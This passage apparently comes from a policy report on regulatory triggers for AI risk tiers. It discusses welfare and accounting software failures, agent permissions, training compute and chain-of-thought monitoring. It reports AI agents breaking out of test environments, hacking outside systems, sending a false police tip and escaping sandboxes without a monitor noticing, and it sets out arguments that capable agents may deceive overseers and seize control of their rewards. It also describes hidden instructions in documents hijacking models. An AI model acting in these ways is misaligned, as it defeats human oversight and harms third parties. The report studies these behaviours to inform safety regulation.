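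### Menus in front of an unchanged model

A company can avoid a trigger based on open-ended input by replacing the text box with a menu or a template, without changing the model. Whether this removes any risk depends on what input can still reach the model.

| What the user sees | What reaches the model | Can a tester try every input? |
|---|---|---|
| A menu of fixed questions | Only text that the company wrote | Yes, if the menu is short |
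| The same menu with a box marked "other" | Anything the user types | No |
| A button marked "summarise my emails" | Anything that other people send | No |
| A template with space for a patient's notes | Anything in the notes | No |

A true menu can reduce risk a great deal. If a health service offers 20 questions for 12 age groups and two sexes, the model will receive only 480 different prompts. Because the answers may vary, the company can run each prompt 300 times, for a total of 144,000 runs. If none fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate of each prompt below about 1%, whatever mix of questions people choose. Users also cannot ask how to make a poison. But the company's server has to reject anything not on the menu. If only the app enforces the limit, a user with some technical skill can send other text directly to the server.

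The button and the template offer much less protection, because they fix the user's choices but not the material the model processes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on set industrial tasks that involved processing documents, such as classifying goods for customs and checking product quality. Hidden instructions in the documents succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%), and in at least 59% of trials for every task. An official who looked only at what the operator could type would have found no open-ended input in these systems.

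Instructing a model to discuss only one subject is a less reliable limit than a menu, because the model may not follow the instruction. The wording of an exemption for narrow systems therefore matters. The GUARD Act exempts a narrow system only if it is "unable to respond" on a range of other topics, which an inspector can test by asking about them. Iowa's law exempts a program "designed to provide outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic", which a company could try to satisfy by describing its intentions.

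A regulator could close most of these gaps by asking whether the model can receive any text, image or file that the provider has not checked. This test would cover the email button and the image classifier in a car, and it would exclude a true menu. It would also cover even more products than the present definitions do, so it would be more useful for identifying systems that need adversarial testing than for deciding which ones belong in a stricter tier.

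## Harm done by fixed, predictable software

Learning in use, random sampling and open-ended input all make a system harder to test fully. A regulator that used them as triggers would be assuming that systems without them can safely stay in a lower tier. Three notorious failures are evidence against that assumption: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system and MCAS, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX. None of the three systems learned in use, sampled its outputs at random or took open-ended input.

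### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Australian law bases those payments on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time.

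An invented case with real rates shows what could go wrong. YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* sets out the 2017 rules for Newstart, then the main unemployment payment. A single adult without children received 538.80 Australian dollars a fortnight. The first $104 of earnings did not reduce the payment. Each dollar between $104 and $254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above $254 reduced it by 60 cents.

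Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights, truthfully declares no income and receives the full payment. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $1,600 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She owes nothing. Her employer reports $20,800 for the year, and averaging turns this into a debt:

1. The software divides $20,800 by 26 and assumes that she earned $800 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job.
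2. On earnings of $800, the payment should have been lower by 0.50 × $150 + 0.60 × $546, or $402.60.
3. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $5,233.80.
4. A 10% penalty brings the bill to $5,757.18.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But the Federal Court of Australia pointed out in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, and thought this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

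People could correct the figures online, but the scheme made this difficult. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, described the obstacles in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It deliberately left the responsible division's telephone number off its letters. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, and the department applied the average when people didn't respond. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

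Deanna Amato, a local government employee, was one of the people who never saw the letters. According to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, the department sent eight of them to an old address, claimed she owed $2,754 and took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. After she went to court, the government recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases of harm caused by AI or similar systems.

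The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach (2026) gave these figures in the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

### Software errors and official decisions

The online system had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. But the averaging worked as the department had designed it, and a tester could have exposed the problem with one invented worker and a calculator.

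Officials had also heard about the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful, and a policy adviser there warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned publicly about averaging in 2017. In the ANU Reporter article *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled his reaction at the time as "they can't possibly have done that".

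The department's earlier practice comes close to a controlled comparison, because the department later gave the match results more authority but hardly changed the matching technique. For years it had matched the same tax records against the same declarations, but a mismatch only led an official to look at the file. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week and treated an unexplained mismatch as a debt.

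The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had engaged in "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis. When the Federal Court approved a $112 million settlement in 2021, on top of refunds, it saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Documents later released by the Commission supported a new claim that some officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. The government did not admit liability, according to the court's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Services Australia expects the first payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

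### Horizon

From 1999, Fujitsu supplied Post Office branches across the UK with an accounting system called Horizon. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered sales and cash movements on set screens, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If the till held less, the Post Office demanded the difference and in many cases prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting.

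In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. In one incident, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen appeared to freeze, the user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of their experiences, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reported in July 2025 that he was satisfied Post Office employees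 "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. In *We apologise unreservedly*, a response to the first volume of the inquiry's report, the Post Office's chair put compensation at over £1.2 billion for 9,100 people.

Horizon was less predictable than Robodebt. Its faults appeared only in unusual circumstances, and a subpostmaster who got a false shortfall one evening could not necessarily reproduce it the next. So a large network of conventional software can behave unpredictably without any of the three features. This is a second argument against the triggers, because they would miss some of the unpredictability they are supposed to detect.

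The bugs alone would have caused many accounting disputes. People went to prison because the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as proof and English courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters could rarely get such evidence.

### MCAS

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft tended to pitch up in some conditions. The software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people, as Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* notes.

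Boeing's MCAS software would produce the same command every time it received the same sensor reading in the same flight conditions. Its design fault was that a single sensor could activate it. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised Boeing for "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from pilots, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). CBS News reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Courthouse News.

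Aviation already had something like a stricter tier for this kind of software, based on its function. The committee found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical. AirInsight explains that this classification would have brought closer scrutiny from the Federal Aviation Administration. MCAS therefore also shows that even a better trigger, based on what software controls, won't help much if the manufacturer decides whether it applies and nobody checks that decision.

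### Where the scale of the harm came from

| | Robodebt | Horizon | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Its results became legal demands for money | Its figures served as proof of debt or theft | It could push an aircraft's nose down |
| Automatic action | Silence led to a debt, usually without an official's review | It calculated shortfalls, but people decided whom to prosecute | It acted without a command from the pilot |
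| Appeal or override | People had to find old payslips, and the department ignored the wider meaning of tribunal rulings | Subpostmasters could rarely examine the system's records | Pilots had seconds to counter software they had not heard of |
| Deployment | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | Branches across the UK for more than 15 years | A worldwide fleet, though two flights caused all the deaths |

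In all three cases, the software had authority and the means of correcting it were weak. The harm did not depend on automatic action, since Post Office staff chose to prosecute, and wide deployment mattered much less for the aircraft than for the welfare system. An official could have found out most of this before launch by asking what the system would control and how someone could stop it. The answers would have been the same whether the software used a neural network or simple arithmetic.

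### Should ordinary law catch these cases?

A defender of technical triggers can reply that the triggers are meant to find new kinds of unpredictability, so missing cases like these is not a defect. On this view, administrative law, criminal procedure and aviation rules should deal with the rest.

It is reasonable to aim architectural triggers at risks that existing law doesn't cover, but this assumes that existing law prevents harm from fixed software. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, was unlawful from the start, yet it ran for more than four years. Tribunal members ruled against its use of income averaging in a number of cases, but their decisions were unpublished, and the department corrected those individual debts while continuing the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in 2017 that the system's rules accurately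 reflected the legislation. In the case of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, the courts did much of the damage by convicting innocent people. The law eventually produced refunds, quashed convictions and a safer Boeing 737 MAX, but only after people had been harmed.

A duty to pass an independent assessment before launch is harder to ignore than a ruling about one person's debt, though some of the Robodebt officials who ignored their own lawyers would probably have ignored the duties of an AI tier too. The department launched the scheme nationally without properly evaluating its pilot or testing the screens on users, and an outside assessor would have had good reason to object to both omissions.

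Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, not only AI, with a clear path to review and published business rules. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions. An article in The New Daily (2026) likewise argued that the same rules should apply to AI and to simpler automation. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who had criticised averaging while the scheme was running, concludes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms that followed protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural causes.

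Leaving simple software to ordinary law also gives agencies a reason to choose it when it is less accurate. Suppose an agency can choose between a trained model that estimates fortnightly earnings fairly well and a formula that estimates them poorly by averaging. If only the model carries extra duties, the agency can avoid those duties by choosing the formula, and more people will receive false debts. The EU's AI Act has this gap, because one of its recitals excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

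### Missing failure rates

Robodebt, Horizon and MCAS are famous because they went badly wrong, so we can't tell from them which kind of system fails more often. Nearly all the software in use at the time lacked the three features, so most disasters would have involved software without them even if the features were very dangerous. Suppose a country had 9,900 fixed systems, of which 1% caused serious harm, and 100 systems with one of the features, of which 10% did. Fixed systems would make up 99 of the 109 harmful systems, or 91%, although each was only a tenth as likely to cause serious harm.

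To measure the difference, a researcher would need to know how many systems with and without each feature were in use, how many people or decisions each system affected, and how it was configured when something went wrong. The systems compared would have to do similar work, such as calculating benefits, because otherwise the result would mostly reflect differences in the work. The study would also need many systems. If 1% of fixed systems and 2% of learning systems caused serious harm each year, it would have to follow about 2,300 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

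Incident databases supply only part of the evidence on harm done by fixed software. In 2022 Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor published a scheme for labelling cases in the AI Incident Database by the system's goal, its technology and the likely technical cause of failure. The labels depend largely on public reports, which often give few details of how a system worked, so the scheme separates known technologies from merely possible ones. Coverage is also uneven. The database includes Robodebt, although the lawyer Raymond Sun said in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it "was not technically an AI system", but many similar failures of simple software probably never reach an AI database.

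A list of incidents cannot give a failure rate, even if every incident is labelled correctly, because it omits the systems that caused none. A compulsory register could make it possible to count those systems if each entry recorded what the system was used for, how many people it affected, and whether it learned during use, sampled its outputs or accepted free-form input.

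## Autonomy, tool use and unreadable reasoning

Robodebt, Horizon and MCAS did so much harm because the software had authority and people could not easily correct or stop it. Several safety researchers propose triggers that are more closely related to those two facts than learning, random sampling or a text box are. Most of their proposals concern agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The triggers include how far ahead an agent plans, how much it does without approval, and whether anyone can read its reasoning. The incidents of 2026 suggest that it is most useful to know what an agent can access. But companies can divide an agent among several products so that no single product seems to have much access.

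### How an agent works

Software that pursues goals is an old idea, as Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) note in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, but most recent interest concerns agents built on language models. A language model alone only produces text. To make an agent, a developer puts it in a loop with tools, a memory and a set of permissions. Suppose a company asks an agent to pay its suppliers:

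1. The software sends the model the task, any relevant notes from earlier sessions and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to open the first invoice.
3. The software checks the request against the permissions. It then carries out the request, refuses it or asks a person.
4. The software adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next request. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is finished or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost.

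An agent's permissions largely determine how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose the model treats a forged invoice for £40,000 as genuine. If the agent can only draft payments, the company gets a bad draft. If it can pay up to £500 without approval, the payment is held until someone reviews it. If it has free use of the bank account, it pays the £40,000. The model has the same weights in each case. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, makes the general point that an agent with more access and higher stakes can do more harm if it acts incorrectly.

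The number of steps an agent takes without human review also matters. Osogami's *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by their sequences of autonomous actions, because training compute does not account for abilities that an agent gains from computation while it runs. Arithmetic supports some rule of this kind. If one action in 1,000 is a harmful mistake, a run of 200 actions has an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999^200). If a person reviews the work every 20 actions, each stretch has only a 2% chance, and the reviewer may catch the mistake before the agent builds on it. Review does not make mistakes less frequent, though, and a reviewer who approves everything will catch none.

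An inspector can count actions in a log, but the count is a crude measure of danger. An agent might read 500 web pages harmlessly and then delete a database with one command. A developer could also reduce the count by having the agent write one script that performs 200 operations.

### A ban on long-term planners

The strictest proposal comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, Science, 2024), which argues that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. It defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

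The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible. In the usual mathematics, the agent maximises a sum of future rewards

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.003% of its value, so the agent has almost no reason to prepare for it. At γ = 0.999 it counts for 90%. A line in the training code can therefore make the difference between a short-term and a long-term planner, which is what makes this proposal a technical trigger.

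The danger comes from how the agent receives its reward. Software or a person has to deliver it, and an agent that took control of that process could give itself the maximum reward indefinitely. People would try to prevent this, so a sufficiently capable agent would get more reward by first deceiving them and then making sure they could not interfere. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive, because an agent that has been switched off cannot pursue any goal.

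The proposal relies on mandatory reporting and controls on production instead of examining the finished agent, on the grounds that testing is unlikely to solve the problem. A capable agent may recognise when a test gives it no real opportunity to escape human control and behave well, but a test that does offer a real opportunity is dangerous to run.

This argument is a reason to worry about advanced agents, but it is weaker evidence about the ones in use today. It depends on how capable the agent is, and nobody knows how capable an agent must be before the incentive to deceive affects its behaviour. Today's leading agents also don't fit the definition neatly, because their developers train a model to predict text before training it with rewards.

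Developers can apply the trigger early, because they know their training objective before training starts. An outsider would need the company's records to check that objective. A regulator would also have to choose a cut-off for the time horizon, and a "step" can be a fraction of a second in one system and an hour's work in another.

A developer could evade the rule by training a model only on short tasks, then running it in a loop with a memory file that contains a five-year plan. The developer could truthfully report that it had never rewarded long-term success. Training only on short tasks might remove some of the danger, since it would not favour seizing control of a distant reward, but the finished agent would still pursue a long-term goal.

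### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposed tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks its developer did not train it for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. The tier is the number of features in which the system is strong, with a separate top tier based on computing power.

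| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |
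| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP for training, or 10^20 FLOP per second for running | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, outperforms any person at that one task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it is in tier 1. OpenAI's o3 was general and reasoned at an expert level, which put it in tier 2.

The Institute counts features because, in its view, combining them makes a system hard to control. An expert program with no autonomy acts only on instructions, and a simple trading bot can act alone but only in its own market. A system with all three features could form plans in many fields and carry them out. This reasoning is plausible for the loss of human control, the risk the Institute cares about most, but it works less well for ordinary accidents. A self-driving car that falls short of expert driving is in tier 1 with AlphaFold, even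 though only the car can hit a pedestrian.

Autonomy also depends on how someone sets up the system. If a customer gave o3 a browser and a command line and left it to work alone for an afternoon, the agent would arguably be strong in all three features and move to tier 3. Its seller would then have to prove mathematically, among other things, that it would never resist being turned off. Nobody can yet prove this about a large neural network. The Institute expects AI systems to write provably safe programs that could replace such networks, but until they do, tier 3 amounts to a ban on selling the most capable agents.

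Progress has made the thresholds less useful for distinguishing leading models. In early 2025, expert-level reasoning across many subjects set o3 apart. As more models reach that level and more companies sell them as agents, most of the industry's main products will fall into the same tier.

### Precursor traits

A US bill introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI systems for having a single dangerous trait. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, "or can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

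The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence if they have even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The term covers anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill names six such characteristics. The first is the ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these characteristics, and companies could not use one internally.

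Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that these traits describe AI that already exists. The libertarian magazine's best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the trait also covers AI that can "automate" it.

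This reading of the bill seems right, but whether it counts against the bill depends on what the sponsors want. They also propose to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules, so covering today's leading models may be part of their aim. The objection is much stronger against using the same list to sort systems into tiers. If every leading model has at least one trait on the list, a regulator cannot use it to decide which of them needs the most attention.

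A narrower bill would be hard to define. Casar has called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The present bill uses the phrase once and doesn't define it. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether it would count if engineers used a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or if the agent also ran the experiments and selected the best results. There is no obvious place to draw a line between those cases and a fully automated laboratory. A company could have an engineer click "approve" at each stage and say that people were still doing the research.

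Measuring how much AI speeds up research would be harder to evade than classifying the activity. If a company achieves in six months what would have taken a year without AI, its research has doubled in speed, whether people or AI systems carried out the steps. But nobody can observe how long the work would have taken without AI, so the speedup is always an estimate, and an evaluator needs inside access to make it. Lorica reports that Anthropic has begun giving METR's researchers access similar to an employee's. He considers it more practical to require a company to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one. Inspectors could find that rule's trigger in the company's records, although he doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough.

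### Tests that reached real systems

Most of the evidence that access matters comes from tests that went wrong. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its work.

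In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) report that OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, and that Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms. Anthropic's agents exploited security flaws to run commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

The AISI incident comes fairly close to isolating the effect of access. The same agents attempting the same tasks in a properly sealed environment could not have harmed anyone outside it. A trigger based on learning, sampling or open-ended input would not have distinguished the two cases, because the agents would have had the same features with or without an internet connection.

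The incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misuse access. AISI's case occurred during a test of hacking ability, which is very different from ordinary work such as booking hotel rooms. Incident reports also tend to leave out the runs in which an agent had internet access and behaved well.

Two incidents reveal a weakness in any trigger that counts only the access someone intended to grant. Lorica describes an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network misconfiguration in September 2026 to reach the internet. AISI reports a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its setup. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing infrastructure. The attempt did no damage and set off a security alert. A list of permissions is a good description of what a weak model can reach, but only a lower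 limit for a model that is good at hacking, so a regulator has to consider permissions and capability together.

Access should remain a useful trigger as technology changes, because control of a bank account or a power station will still matter. An inspector can also check what a system can access by comparing the operator's configuration with its logs, although the operator may change the settings the next day.

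### Reasoning without text

Permissions limit what an agent can do, and monitoring is supposed to catch misuse within those limits. One common way to monitor an agent is to have another AI model read its reasoning. This works because a language model can get only so far in a single step of computation, a limit researchers call its depth (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). To solve a hard problem, the model writes down an intermediate result, takes that text back in as input and continues. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or CoT. If an agent's chain of thought includes a plan to delete the activity logs, a monitor can block the action before it happens.

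A different architecture can reduce a model's need to write down intermediate results. In a standard language model, the computation for each token passes once through a stack of layers. Suppose the stack has 100 layers and a puzzle takes 300 steps, each of which depends on the one before and needs one layer. The model has to write down at least two intermediate results. If the developer instead loops the computation through the same stack four times for each token, the model has room for 400 steps and can write the answer immediately, so a monitor would see only the answer.

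In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's documentation for Astra confirms that monitoring had become harder. As quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, the documentation warns that Astra's written reasoning is often shorter and may "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs".

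Concern about unreadable reasoning began before Astra. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well others could monitor their models. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI companies must not gain capability by sacrificing scrutiny. A stricter tier for architectures that reason without text would place extra requirements on developers who make that trade. Developers would know about those requirements when designing a model, long before anyone could test it.

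A trigger based on unreadable reasoning would need a careful definition, because nearly all neural networks, including image classifiers and AlphaFold, work without written reasoning. The lack of written reasoning is worrying mainly when an agent can do serious damage and its operator relies on reading its reasoning to prevent that damage, so the trigger would have to include both conditions.

### Growth without a new architecture

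Researchers can measure unwritten reasoning directly by making a model answer without writing out any working. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this with 43 sets of test questions. For each model, it estimated how long a person would typically need for questions that the model answers correctly half the time. GPT-5.5's figure was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Seven doublings imply a figure of between one and two seconds for the models of 2019.

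Astra then far exceeded the trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model AISI had tested. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes, with a wide margin of error because Astra could do nearly all of the tasks. The same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

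The jump could suggest that architecture is the right trigger, but the years before it suggest otherwise. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning and that better pre-training does too. The researchers judged pre-training by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

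perplexity = e^(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual i-th token, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives 50% has a perplexity of 2. Developers constantly try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at almost everything. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and that architectural changes can add to the effect.

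A developer could therefore keep the standard architecture and train a better model that solves long problems without writing out its reasoning. An architectural trigger would miss that model, but would flag a small looped model that could barely do arithmetic without writing out the steps. A regulator that cares about unwritten reasoning has to measure it and set a threshold, for example at problems that take a person ten minutes. Redwood Research suggests that companies track this measurement, and draganover wants the leading laboratories to publish how it changes with perplexity.

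Outsiders can also measure a model's unwritten reasoning more easily than they can learn its architecture. Independent researchers could test Astra's unwritten reasoning, whereas the public learned about its architecture from a press report. But the tests were already close to the limit of what they could measure, so a regulator would need harder ones for each generation of models.

The figure still doesn't directly measure danger. Wang and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy for how well a monitor works. A model that can reason silently may still usually write its reasoning down, and a model that is poor at silent reasoning can still leave out the incriminating part. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. By December, AISI had found that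 recent models were better at omitting particular content when told to, although they could rarely do so over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also tested monitors that see an agent's actions but not its reasoning. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running software. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without being detected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The model's safeguards were switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so, a company that can no longer read an agent's reasoning cannot assume that monitoring its actions will fully compensate.

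### Dividing an agent among several products

A company can often keep its agent out of a strict tier by leaving out a part and letting the customer add it. Suppose one firm sells a model that only returns text, and another sells software that connects any model to a company's email and bank account. A customer who joins the two and chooses the permissions then has an autonomous agent, although neither firm sold one.

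An agent can also be split by task. One product writes a plan of 200 actions, another carries them out ten at a time, and a third decides whether to continue. If the regulator counts actions separately for each product, the longest autonomous sequence is ten actions. Adding a person who approves hundreds of requests a day would similarly shorten the counted sequence without necessarily adding much oversight.

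These arrangements differ from reducing an agent's access. An operator that avoids a strict tier by limiting its agent to drafting payments has made the agent less dangerous, which is the purpose of the trigger. Dividing the same access among three suppliers does not reduce the danger, and it makes it harder to say who is responsible.

To prevent this, a regulator could assess the assembled system and place the duties on whoever sets its permissions. That would cover the customer who connects a model to a bank account, but many customers would be small firms that couldn't test a model. The developer could test it but doesn't know what its customers will connect. The Sanders and Casar definition partly addresses this by referring to systems that someone can "easily" modify. A regulator could likewise judge a model as if it had the tools that an ordinary customer could add in a day.

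Nearly every leading language model would count as a potential agent under that rule, so it would do little to distinguish between developers. It would work better for deciding what a developer has to test than for choosing its tier. Permissions distinguish much better between operators' systems. An agent that can move money, control machinery or run commands on other people's computers needs closer supervision than one that can only search a library catalogue, even if both use the same model.

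## Training compute as a trigger

Permissions describe one agent as used by one company. Lawmakers who want to regulate the developer of the underlying model need a fact about the model itself, and most of them have chosen training compute. Its main advantage is still that a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it has become a weaker guide to what a model can do, and some ways of building a capable model now use far less compute than any legal threshold.

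### Counting the operations

Training compute is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, while the figure on a chip's data sheet is a speed. For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

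Suppose a developer trains a model with 140 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.4 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25

The number of chips and the length of the run give a second estimate of training compute, which someone outside the company can use as a check. If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips will need about 29 days to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that run costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the same prices.

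For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula should count only those weights. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the smaller number gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's line. An official who counted all 671 billion weights would get 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the line.

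### Where the lines are

The EU has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the authorities within two weeks of crossing this threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), but can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable or has as much impact. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, to help decide which models count as general-purpose.

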